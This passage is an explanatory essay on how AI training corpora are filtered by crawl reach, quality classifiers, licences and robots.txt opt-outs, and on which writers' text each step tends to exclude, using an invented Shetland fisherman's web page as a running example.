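# Filtering AI Training Data by Provenance and Quality: Which Voices Are Lost

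## How web text is turned into training data

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. The idea is decades old, as Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith point out in *Language Models* (2023), but the scale is new. One recent model, described in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), was trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that software cuts text into. Only the web can supply that much text, and much of the web is menus, spam, error messages and copies of other pages, so developers discard most of what they collect.

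Developers select web text for training with filters, which are rules or models that determine whether a document stays in the training data. Some filters use a page's provenance, the record of who or what wrote it, when, and where it appeared. Others use quality signals, which are measurable features used as a proxy for the text's worth, such as its length or a score from another model. Both kinds let some people's writing through more readily than other people's.

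An invented web page can show where text drops out. Suppose a fisherman in Shetland, the islands north of mainland Scotland, posts an account of a storm on his village's website. He writes in English, with the dialogue in the local dialect of Scots.

### Crawling

A crawler, a program that fetches web pages and follows their links, first has to reach the page. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that almost every other developer that discloses a source uses Common Crawl, a free archive that a small Californian nonprofit has built since 2008. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens in the training data for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that led to ChatGPT. Its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, according to *August 2026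 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026).

That is a small part of the web, and links determine which part. Since 2017 Common Crawl has ranked domains by harmonic centrality. The score of a domain *x* is the sum, over every other domain *y*, of 1/*d*, where *d* is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. A domain that links directly to *x* adds 1, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no route to *x* adds nothing. The crawler is more likely to visit a domain with a high score, and it takes more pages from it. It may skip a village website with a handful of inbound links, or visit the site without taking the page about the storm.

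Baack, who interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer, concludes that this procedure makes material from digitally marginalised communities less likely to enter the archive. Baack infers this from how the crawl works and does not count the missing pages. A simulation by a Common Crawl researcher, reported in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), gives the conclusion some support. With a budget of 10% of the available pages, visiting sites in order of centrality reached 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .pt), while a random order reached 422. Common Crawl's machines are also in the United States, and multilingual sites tend to serve them the English version, which skews the archive towards English. To correct for this, Common Crawl now takes suggested links for under-covered languages and has asked native speakers to review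 them.

### Extraction, language and duplicates

A fetched page arrives as HTML, the code behind a web page, which mixes the main text with navigation bars and cookie notices. Common Crawl also supplies plain text, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which documents a Turkish model, reports that this version still contains text from menus and therefore uses a dedicated program to extract text from the raw files instead. *FLUX* (2026) describes the choice of extraction program as a trade-off between how much text survives, how clean it is and how much computing it requires. In a pipeline for European Portuguese, described in *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), extraction alone reduced the number of documents from 3.44 billion to 1.65 billion.

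The next step is language identification, in which a program labels the language of each text and gives the label a confidence score. The developer sets a minimum score. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on models for Portuguese, reports two passes with different programs and a minimum of 0.87 on the second. A page that mixes English and Shetland dialect could plausibly score below such a minimum for English and not reach it for any other language.

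Developers also remove duplicates. To find exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps only the first document with a given fingerprint. To find near-copies, developers usually use a technique called MinHash. The program cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, converts every run into a number with a hash function (a formula that scrambles its input), and records the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals *s*, the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in both together. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a signature. *MoganBert-TR* uses 14 groups of 8 hashes and treats two documents as candidate duplicates if all 8 hashes match in at least one group, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. This probability is about 92% when *s* is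 80% and about 5% when *s* is 50%.

Removing exact copies affects some sources more than others. For a Somali corpus, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that exact copies made up 17.27% of the documents from one large web collection and 0.16% of those from the Somali Wikipedia. One copy always stays, so no unique text is lost. But if a newspaper reprints the fisherman's account, the copy that stays may be the newspaper's, and later filters will then check the newspaper's web address.

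### Filters for quality and harm

The remaining documents then go through tests of quality and harm. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides every such test into a utility function *v*(*x*), which gives a document *x* a number, and a selection mechanism, which determines from that number whether the document is kept, for instance "keep *x* if *v*(*x*) > 0.9". The number can be a crude measure such as a word count, or the estimated likelihood that the document is a Wikipedia article. In the second case, Wikipedia is the reference corpus, the set of texts that the filter treats as good.

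Most pipelines apply several such tests in sequence. The Hindi pipeline in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) first filters by provenance, using a list of web addresses to exclude. It then applies rules about the form of the text, and finally a language model rates each document for educational value and toxicity. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* includes grammatical correctness among its scores, and the Shetland dialogue would be unlikely to score well on it.

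Provenance and quality are separate criteria in principle, but they overlap in practice. Baack describes Pile-CC, a widely reused filtered version of Common Crawl. Its makers used a trained classifier to favor pages similar to those that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. The classifier's only input is text, but its standard for good text depends on provenance because it is based on pages that Reddit users recommended.

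Ostendorff measured how much page scores vary by website. Across ten classifiers, between 43% and 62% of the variation in page scores lay between sites rather than within them, so a few pages from a site give a fair idea of how its other pages will score. Some websites are better written than others, so this alone does not show that the classifiers recognise sources. A sharper test keeps the content roughly the same and changes the style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score from an "educational" classifier enough for it to be included in the training data.

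Part of a quality filter's effect comes from favouring certain kinds of page, and the size of that part differs a good deal from one filter to the next. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as academic writing or comment sections. They then copied only the proportions of topics and formats that a quality filter produces, and picked pages at random within each. For FineWeb-Edu, a filter for educational value, the proportions alone recovered 84% of the average gain in test scores. For the filter of another corpus, DCLM, they recovered only 35%.

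### Mixing, pretraining and fine-tuning

A filter either keeps a document or removes it. Mixing, as Albalak and colleagues describe it, can include a document any number of times, so developers may repeat some sources several times and thin out others. The resulting corpus is used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model predicts each next token and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual token more probable. Documents that were filtered out contribute nothing to those adjustments. The proportions also matter, because a model generally does better on new text of a kind that is common in its training data.

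Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, selected datasets, such as example answers or human preferences between answers. Fewer people influence the model at this stage, and they are easier to identify. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that annotators' judgements shape what a model favours, though managers and clients often choose the values that annotators apply. Most people whose web pages are in the pretraining corpus do not know that their pages are there.

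### How small losses compound

A group's retention rate is the share of its documents that a filter keeps. Relative retention is one group's retention rate divided by another's, and a value below 1 means the first group loses a larger share of its documents. In the Somali example, the filter kept about 83% of the web collection's documents and nearly all of Wikipedia's, so the web collection's retention relative to Wikipedia was about 0.83.

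Differences of that size compound when several filters run in a row, even if they look tolerable in a single filter. In the following invented example, group B supplies 5% of the initial text and group A supplies the rest. Each of four successive filters keeps 90% of the text it receives from A and 70% of the text it receives from B.

| After filter | A's text remaining | B's text remaining | Relative retention (B to A) | B's share of the corpus |
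|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 70.0% | 0.78 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 49.0% | 0.60 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 34.3% | 0.47 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 24.0% | 0.37 | 1.9% |

Relative retention multiplies from step to step, so an audit of any single filter would show 0.78 and miss the combined figure of 0.37. The example assumes that each filter removes additional pages. If all four flagged the same 30% of B's pages, B would keep 70% of its text. Real filters presumably fall between these two cases, so the combined effect can be known only by measuring retention at the end of the whole pipeline.

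Real pipelines also remove much more text overall. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, rules about the form of the text cut the 1.65 billion extracted documents to 731 million, and removing duplicates within each collection left 148 million, about 4% of the original 3.44 billion. Quality classification and deduplication across collections then cut the remaining tokens from 176 billion to 41 billion. Much of the removed text was repetition, but the totals do not show whose text made up the rest of the loss, and corpus builders seldom publish retention rates by group.

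### Absent from what, and whose text?

The Shetland account may be missing from a training corpus because the fisherman only told it aloud, because no crawler fetched the page it was on, or because a filter removed the page after it was crawled. The filter is responsible only in the last case. Comparing a group's share of the corpus with its share of the population does not separate these cases. Measuring a filter's effect requires comparing the text that went into it with the text that came out.

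A crawl can miss a large share of pages even in well-connected parts of the web. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) studied 15 crawls of German university sites, made with a different crawler from Common Crawl's. If each crawl captures a fraction *c* of the reachable pages and a fraction *α* of pages survives each year, two crawls *t* years apart should overlap by *cα*ᵗ. Extending the observed overlaps back to *t* = 0 gives an estimate of about 46% for *c*. The method treats each crawl as a roughly even sample of the reachable pages, which real crawls are not.

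Crawls also miss good pages. Ostendorff estimates that a single crawl in early 2024 left out 58 million pages with known addresses that a strict quality filter would have kept, many of them on the sites of news publishers and scholarly repositories. This estimate is based on the assumption that a site's unfetched pages resemble its fetched ones. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) observe in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can restore such pages. It is often unclear how much of an individual site is missing, because Common Crawl (2026) revisits slow-changing pages less and less often, and a page missing from the latest crawl may be in an older one.

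"A group's text" can mean text about the group, by its members, or in its language. A London journalist's guide to Shetland is about Shetlanders. A Shetland fisherman's letter to a newspaper on tax law, written in standard English, is by one. A poem in Shetland dialect by a student in Aberdeen is in their language, whether or not the student is a Shetlander. A filter can keep one of these and remove another, and a corpus can hold plenty of text about a group but very little by it. Software can detect traces of dialect and subject, but authorship often leaves none, so researchers who want to know whose writing a filter removes have to use proxies.

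### The dispute over filtering

Developers have good reason to filter. Wettig and colleagues trained models of one billion parameters on equal amounts of text from the same pool, and average accuracy on nine standard tests rose from 51.6% without a quality classifier to 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu and 55.1% with DCLM's. Filters also help keep out synthetic text, the output of other language models. Repeated training on such text can cause model collapse, a loss of quality or variety. The objection is that every criterion favours some writers, and that "better" means better on the chosen tests. FineWeb-Edu lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.5% to 56.0%. It also raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting held-out text, from 12.1 to 14.7. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes the gain largely to the removal of bad pages rather than to likeness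 to the approved texts, which suggests that a filter might keep much of the benefit while excluding fewer unusual writers. None of the nine tests measures how well a model handles dialect, so a filter that removed every page like the fisherman's could still improve the scores on all of them.

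## Keeping only text with a known source and licence

Quality filters select pages by how they read. A stricter proposal is to ignore style and admit a document only if the developer can show where it came from and on what terms others may reuse it. An ordinary web pipeline keeps a page unless there is a reason to remove it, while a licence filter removes every page without a known source and licence. Because copyright covers most original writing automatically, the filter treats a page with no licence notice as one that can't be reused. The Shetland fisherman may be happy for anyone to reuse his account of the storm, but if his village's website carries no licence notice, the filter removes his account.

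The case for the proposal is partly legal and ethical. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) cites the many lawsuits against developers and a sharp rise in mid-2023 in the number of websites blocking AI crawlers. Both suggest that many writers never agreed to have their work used for training. The case is also scientific, because outsiders can study a corpus only if its makers can publish it. Copyright complaints have already forced some corpora offline, including the Pile, a widely used collection from 2020.

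### What counts as open

The Common Pile, an English corpus built from 30 sources, accepts text in the public domain, where no copyright applies. A text may be in the public domain because its copyright has expired, as it had by 2024 for books published in the United States before 1929, or because it never had one, as with the official writing of US federal employees. An owner can also give up copyright, for example by using CC0, a standard declaration from the organisation Creative Commons.

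The corpus also accepts text under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. Open licences include CC BY, which requires credit; CC BY-SA, which also requires adapted versions to carry the same licence; and common software licences such as MIT. Licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions do not qualify, so the filter excludes a blog whose author forbids only commercial copying, just as it excludes one whose author forbids all copying.

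An open licence is also imperfect evidence that an author consented to AI training. Kandpal and colleagues concede that an author who chose one may never have thought of language models, although most such licences cover media and formats not yet invented.

### Checking a licence

People sometimes repost copyrighted work under an open licence that they had no right to grant, which is called "licence laundering". Song lyrics on fan wikis are a typical case, and Kandpal and colleagues excluded wikis from the Common Pile if they seemed to consist of lyrics. Large web corpora such as FineWeb also carry an open licence, but that licence covers the collection and does not change the copyright in individual pages. *Multi-SFT* (2026) points to many openly licensed datasets whose text came from GPT-4 or Gemini, although those models' terms forbid using it to train competitors. For this reason, Kandpal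 and colleagues also leave out datasets of text generated by language models.

Software is bad at identifying licences. Many sites display theirs as an image, which a text search misses. Some writers contradict themselves ("All rights reserved / CC-BY"), and a Creative Commons mark on a page may apply only to a photograph. The team therefore relied heavily on human judgement. For web text, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for the marks of three acceptable licences, then examined by hand the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept the 537 where the licence covered all the writing. For YouTube, they picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original speech under CC BY and transcribed 1.1 million videos. They rejected some large catalogues, including OpenAlex, an index of scholarly papers, because they did not trust the licence information.

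This careful checking excludes small sites for reasons unrelated to law. The village website could carry a correct CC BY notice and still be missing, because nobody examined the domains below the top 1,000. Each snapshot yielded about 5 million usable pages on average, before duplicates between snapshots were removed. A recent Common Crawl snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages, so roughly one page in 400 was usable. That figure also reflects filters for language and form, and no one knows how much openly licensed text the unexamined domains hold.

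### Which sources survive

The Common Pile began as 7.6 terabytes of text. Further filtering and deduplication reduced it to 1.8, with most of the loss in computer code. The team then mixed the sources in new proportions for training. Grouped by kind, the sources have these shares:

| Kind of source | Share of filtered text | Share of training mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, court rulings and other government text | 43% | 9% |
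| Research papers and abstracts | 19% | 34% |
| Code and programmers' discussions | 17% | 20% |
| Books out of copyright | 7% | 2% |
| Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | 5% | 13% |
| Wikipedia and other wikis | 4% | 10% |
| Web pages and news under Creative Commons licences | 3% | 9% |
| Open-access books and course materials, video transcripts, task datasets | 2% | 3% |

Kandpal and colleagues set the mixture by training a small model on each large source and comparing the models' scores on standard tests. They repeated the better sources up to six times and used only a quarter of some others. Patents fell from 36% of the text to 4%, while the largest collection of research papers rose from 10% to 27%. They selected documents mainly by licence, but the test scores determined how much each kind of writer counted.

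Without repetition, the filtered text comes to roughly 460 billion tokens. *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, by comparison, describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion.

### How well models learn from licensed text

To compare corpora fairly, Kandpal and colleagues trained otherwise identical models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens from each of seven corpora. They then gave every model the same seven tests. The table shows four of the tests, in per cent, and the mean of all seven. (The averages printed in the paper run one to two points higher than the seven scores imply, but they rank the corpora in the same order.)

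| Corpus | Openly licensed? | ARC (school science) | MMLU (academic subjects) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | PIQA (physical common sense) | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | No | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 42.4 |
| OSCAR | No | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 39.4 |
| Common Pile, filtered | Yes | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 39.2 |
| The Pile | No | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 38.0 |
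| Common Corpus | Yes | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 35.7 |
| Open License Corpus | Yes | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 35.3 |
| KL3M | Yes | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 34.2 |

The Common Pile beats the other open corpora on every test, though Common Corpus is at a disadvantage because it is multilingual and the tests were in English. The Common Pile also matches FineWeb, a modern filtered web corpus, on school science. (The MMLU scores are of little use here, since guessing among four answers would give 25%.) It does much worse on everyday knowledge, trailing FineWeb by 8.3 points on HellaSwag and 7.6 on PIQA. Kandpal and colleagues connect the HellaSwag result to the work of Wettig and colleagues, who found that the test depends most on pages such as personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sport. The Common Pile has few such pages. This explanation is plausible but untested,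 and the HellaSwag gap is the closest these results come to measuring the effect of leaving out ordinary people's writing.

The team also trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. It averaged 54.7 over eleven tests, against 53.4 for Meta's first Llama model of the same size and training budget. The lead depends on the two coding tests. Without them, the licensed model averages 58.9 and Llama 59.9, and on HellaSwag the licensed model scores 62.6 to Llama's 76.2. A second version, trained on 2 trillion tokens, averaged 57.4, between Llama 2 (55.8) and DeepSeekLLM (58.8), but training it required repeating some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3. On these averages, a model trained on licensed text can perform about as well as models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, but there is far too little licensed text to train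 a model on the scale that developers now use.

### Older text and more languages

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) drew on a wider range of sources for *Common Corpus*, which holds about 2 trillion tokens. Digitised books and newspapers supply 44%, government documents 20%, code and science 14% each, and web sources such as Wikipedia only 4%. The rest comes from Wikidata, a database of facts that the team turned into simple sentences.

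Much of this text is very old. Copyright usually lasts for 70 years after the author's death, and libraries often do not know when an author died, so for many European collections the team kept only titles published before 1884. By contrast, about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, judging by sources with reliable dates. Old newspapers also scan badly. In one French example from 1793, software failed to recognise 41% of short runs of words. To repair such text, Langlais and colleagues built a correction program on top of Meta's Llama 3. They acknowledge that it can rewrite badly damaged pages rather than correct them, so a page with a known source and licence can still contain a language model's wording.

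English accounts for about 48% of all tokens, French for 14% and German for 6%. Further down the list, the order has little to do with how many people speak a language:

| Language | Tokens in Common Corpus (billions) |
|---|---|
| Latin | 36.0 |
| Maltese | 3.6 |
| Arabic | 2.7 |
| Chinese | 2.2 |
| Vietnamese | 0.6 |
| Hindi | 0.5 |

Latin, which has no native speakers, has about 78 times as much text as Hindi. Maltese ranks above Arabic, presumably because the European Union publishes its laws in Maltese. None of the 50 languages with the most text comes from sub-Saharan Africa. Software assigned the language labels, so some of the smaller figures may be wrong, but such errors are very unlikely to reverse the pattern.

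The skew arises partly because Langlais and colleagues, to be sure of the legal position, took heritage texts only from institutions in the United States or the EU. Despite this rule, their list also includes newspapers from New Zealand's national library, some in Māori. A Shetland newspaper from 1880 is old enough to qualify, but under the stated rule it could be included only if an American or EU library had a copy.

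Common Corpus has a looser standard of proof than the Common Pile in one respect, because nearly 10% of it comes from OpenAlex, which Kandpal and colleagues rejected for inaccurate licence data. National projects face the same trade-off between certainty about licences and quantity of text. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) gathered 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German from 41 sources for *The German Commons*, and they describe such text as critically scarce outside English. For the *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) found 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training corpus contained, but their "Dutch-first" collection has nearly six times as much English.

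Those Dutch texts show that requiring a known source and licence can bring writing in as well as keep it out. When Langlais and colleagues compared their corpus with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, fewer than 2% of pages overlapped. Ordinary web crawls mostly miss scanned books and official PDFs, even though these are open to anyone.

### Who has papers to show

Writers whose work passes a licence filter mostly belong to institutions that settle the licence for them. US law puts federal documents in the public domain. Research funders and universities require open access. Wikipedia requires its editors to contribute under CC BY-SA, and the free-software movement made open licences normal among programmers. Books by long-dead authors pass if a library has kept and scanned them.

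Whether forum posts are kept depends on their licence and has little to do with their style. Stack Exchange applies an open licence to everything its users post, so their posts are in the Common Pile. Comments on GitHub, where programmers share code, take the licence of the project they discuss. The public chat rooms of Ubuntu, a free operating system, are in the public domain. These three sources make up a fifth of the training mixture. Hacker News, a discussion site with a similar audience, is absent because it has no open licence. Most of the informal English that gets in was written by programmers. The supply is also fragile. Stack Exchange stopped posting its public archive in July 2024, so the Common Pile uses copies that volunteers uploaded that December, with gaps filled from the last official archive.

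Someone who writes in a private Facebook group or a messaging app has no comparable route. Crawlers usually cannot reach the text, and the platform does not give it an open licence. Communities that pass on knowledge mainly by speech leave little text to license, and recordings help only a little. Transcribed video makes up 0.5% of the Common Pile's mixture, and all of it passed an English-language filter. Where libraries lack money for scanning, or war or climate has destroyed their collections, there is no text with a known source and licence even from authors who died centuries ago. Small publishers can be included if they choose an open licence, as the magazine Minority Africa and the Zimbabwean fact-checker ZimFact did, but all the news sites together supply only 0.04% of the mixture.

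The shares by source and language were measured from the corpora, but the loss of voices from closed platforms, oral communities and places with weak archives is inferred from the rules for including text. Neither corpus began with a sample of everybody's writing against which that loss could be measured.

### What a signature or a date can prove

Signed metadata could, in principle, let a writer with no institution behind them document where their text came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets technical standards, has designed "content credentials" for this kind of documentation. Under its *Content Credentials* specification, software collects statements about a work, such as how someone made it, into a claim and signs the claim with a cryptographic key. The signature depends on X.509 certificates (C2PA, 2025), the kind that secure websites use,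 which link a key to a named holder. If anyone later changes the text, the signature no longer matches. A trusted time-stamp can add what C2PA's implementation guidance calls "proof of existence" at a given time.

A valid credential therefore shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact text. If it includes a time-stamp, it also shows that the text existed by that time. It does not show that the attached statements are true, that the signer wrote or owns the text, or that a human wrote it, since someone can sign an answer pasted from a chatbot. According to the World Privacy Forum, verifying people's identity has moved outside the core specification. A missing credential proves nothing about a text, because almost all existing text lacks one.

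Credentials are also harder to attach to plain text than to a photograph, because an image file has room for metadata and a paragraph is only characters. The *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* offers three solutions: invisible characters within the text, a visible block of code, or an element in the web page's HTML. According to a Unicode Consortium document from January 2026, the invisible characters break the rules of Unicode, the standard for encoding text. Programs that extract the main text from web pages would probably discard the HTML element, so a credential could disappear before any filter checked for it. The fisherman would first need signing software and a certificate that developers trust, which a newspaper could get more easily.

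A date is simpler evidence that a person wrote a page. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a corpus that stops just before then avoids the many machine-written pages that followed, without relying on a detector. A capture in a web archive shows that a page existed on that day, while the date printed on a page may be false. Even a reliable date does not prove human authorship, because GPT-3, machine translation and automated spam all existed earlier. A date also gives no information about the licence.

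A cut-off date excludes everything by people who first wrote online after it. The loss grows every year, though it still looks bearable in the Common Pile's web collection, where snapshots from 2023 and 2024 supply about 14% of the words before duplicates between snapshots are removed. Printed books offer another way to be sure of a date. A Chinese industry bulletin, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), carried a report in July that AI companies were buying old books in bulk for "pure" training text. This practice favours long-published authors, as the expiry of copyright does.

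### Records and disclosure laws

Developers can document their sources without excluding texts whose source is unknown. Apache Sourcelume, a project of the Apache Software Foundation, provides a common format for recording where a dataset came from, who handled it and what licence it has. Its makers have tried this format on a Danish corpus. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) adds a second kind of record, for models, in which the developer lists the datasets used and the number of tokens from each, and marks the list as complete, partial or undisclosed. Sourcelume does not check whether the records are true, but their fixed format lets outsiders compare developers' claims. These records would make it easier to calculate each source's share of the training data, but they would not show who wrote the pages in a dataset labelled "web text".

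*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes two laws that now require some disclosure of training data. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories, including how they filtered it. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training data. So far, the disclosures have contained little detail. OpenAI's statement lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, a description that would fit nearly any large model. xAI challenged the Californian law, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets. It lost in a federal court in March and is appealing.

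Orr also objects that even a precise list of contents would leave out why developers chose those contents, how their crawlers ranked pages and what alternatives they rejected. Documentation written afterwards makes improvised decisions look like a tidy procedure, so nobody can see where they might have contested one. Orr is right about the process, and the point applies especially to exclusions, because a list of what is in a corpus cannot show what a filter removed. But Orr is too pessimistic about what detail can reveal. The imbalance between Latin and Hindi is visible only because Common Corpus reports token counts by language. If the law required the same counts before and after each filter, outsiders could calculate retention rates without knowing anybody's motives.

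### When the state approves the sources

In China, a body close to the state supplies documented text. On 15 September 2026, the Cyber Security Association of China released version 4.0 of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, 120 gigabytes of text, at an AI safety forum during national cybersecurity week. IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026), which relays the association's announcement, describes the corpus in its headline as "trusted" data for training large models. 钛媒体's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，数据量120GB* (2026) reports that the association plans to keep expanding it with the national internet emergency centre.

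"Trusted" can mean accurate, lawful or politically acceptable, and a body responsible for security has reason to care about all three. David Cowhig, who translates Chinese official documents, takes this view in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (2026). He writes that the corpus helps to make up for the shortage of Chinese in global web data, and that in the process "ideologically suspect material may be filtered out". This is an inference from who selects the text, and only a comparison of accepted with rejected sources could confirm it. A licence filter excludes a dissident's essay if it has no licence, which the author can fix by adding one. But an official body that decides which sources are trustworthy can exclude the same essay even if it has a known author, a reliable date and an open licence.

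The size of such a corpus still gives developers a practical reason to accept it. 120 gigabytes of uncompressed text would hold up to 40 billion Chinese characters at three bytes each, while Common Corpus has 2.2 billion tokens of Chinese.

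## Respecting requests not to be used for training

Under an opt-out, unlike a licence filter, a page stays in the training data unless someone has asked developers to leave it out. Website owners usually make that request in robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a site's address. The format dates from the mid-1990s, when owners wanted to keep crawlers from overloading their servers, and was not designed for AI training.

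### How a robots.txt file works

Suppose the volunteer who runs the Shetland village website publishes this file:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `User-agent: GPTBot` | The next rule is for GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. |
| `Disallow: /` | GPTBot should fetch nothing. The slash stands for every address on the site. |
| `User-agent: CCBot` | The next rule is for Common Crawl's crawler. |
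| `Disallow: /` | CCBot should fetch nothing either. |
| `User-agent: *` | The remaining lines are for every crawler not named above. |
| `Disallow: /drafts/` | These crawlers should stay out of the drafts folder but may fetch the rest. |
| `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` | They may use the pages for search but not for training AI. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages on behalf of other sites, introduced this kind of line in 2025. |

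Most opt-outs name individual crawlers, so a site owner has to know what each developer calls its crawler, and many don't. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three training corpora. Among sites that restricted any AI crawler, 91.5% restricted OpenAI's but only 52.2% restricted Meta's. Some sites (4.5%) blocked crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise but did not block its real crawler.

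An opt-out can also have effects the owner didn't intend. Blocking CCBot keeps a site out of an archive that scholars use for work unrelated to AI. Other crawlers gather pages for both search and training, so a rule against training can make a site harder to find. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that these mixed-use crawlers make more than a third of classified crawler requests.

Crawlers can ignore the file. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) cites evidence that crawlers comply less as the rules get stricter, and that some pose as crawlers with wider access. The large AI companies' crawlers seem to comply more reliably. Even when a crawler complies, it follows the request of whoever runs the site, so if the fisherman wants his account used and the volunteer who runs the site doesn't, the crawler will skip it.

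### Old crawls and new requests

Common Crawl's crawler follows the robots.txt file in place when it visits a site. If in 2019 it copied an account of a storm from a volunteer's website, and the volunteer blocked the crawler in 2024, later crawls will lack the page, but the 2019 copy will stay in the archive. A developer who builds a corpus from old crawls will still get the 2019 copy.

The alternative is to download each site's current robots.txt file and delete the pages it blocks from every earlier crawl as well. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this in *Apertus* for a pair of Swiss language models, applying the files of January 2025 to crawls going back to 2013. The method covers owners who objected only after they heard of AI training, as most did. But if a domain has changed hands, the new owner's file determines whether the old owner's writing is kept. If a site has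 closed, there is no file to download, and under the Apertus rule its pages stay in.

Neither method reaches copies of a text on other sites, or models that developers have already trained.

### Who opts out

Large sites opt out far more often than small ones. Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens, against 3.4% of a random sample. A filter that dropped all such domains would keep 73.5% of the large ones and 96.6% of the sampled ones, a relative retention of 0.76 by domain count. News and periodicals made up half of the large domains but only 5% of the random sample. Websites of organisations and private individuals made up 13% of the large domains and 71% of the sample.

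The restrictions were also recent. Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens under a full block rose from about 1% to 5–7% in the three corpora. For news sites among the largest domains, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

Reputable news sites bar AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) examined the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable group barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, against 9.1% of the misinformation group. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. Popularity does not explain the gap, since 10 of the 14 working misinformation sites among the 10,000 most visited domains barred no AI crawlers.

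Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training data, so their study does not show that developers who obey robots.txt now train on more falsehood. Their list is also mostly of English-language sites. They separately tested whether servers refuse requests regardless of what the robots.txt file contains. When they sent requests under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused them. Some sites whose robots.txt files allow crawling therefore block it in practice.

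### When a platform decides

Often an opt-out is a default setting in the site's software, but these counts treat it as the owner's decision. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and matched their files against the templates of web platforms. The share of sites that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Platform and hosting defaults produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs, 71% of the Slovak ones, and between 15% and 20% of those in the other three countries.

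Most of the Czech and Slovak figures come from one company, Shoptet, which hosts online shops and appears to have added a no-training line to its customers' files in August or September 2026. Without that template, the Czech rate would drop to 0.84%. Few owners change such settings, whichever way they are set by default. Between 60% and 95% of sites carry the signal on platforms that opt customers out by default, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners must switch it on.

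Defaults are overrepresented in these lists, however, because Lawenda took the domains from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the official Slovak register of domains, 4.30% of sites opted out, and defaults accounted for 30% of those opt-outs. On the Common Crawl list, 2.94% of sites opted out. The usual method of sampling from Common Crawl therefore misses about a third of opt-outs in Slovakia, disproportionately those that owners chose themselves.

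In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect machine-readable opt-outs. It is still unclear whether a platform's default setting counts as the rightholder's decision. It is also unclear how to treat silence, since a shopkeeper on a platform with no opt-out setting has not agreed to anything.

### What compliance costs a model

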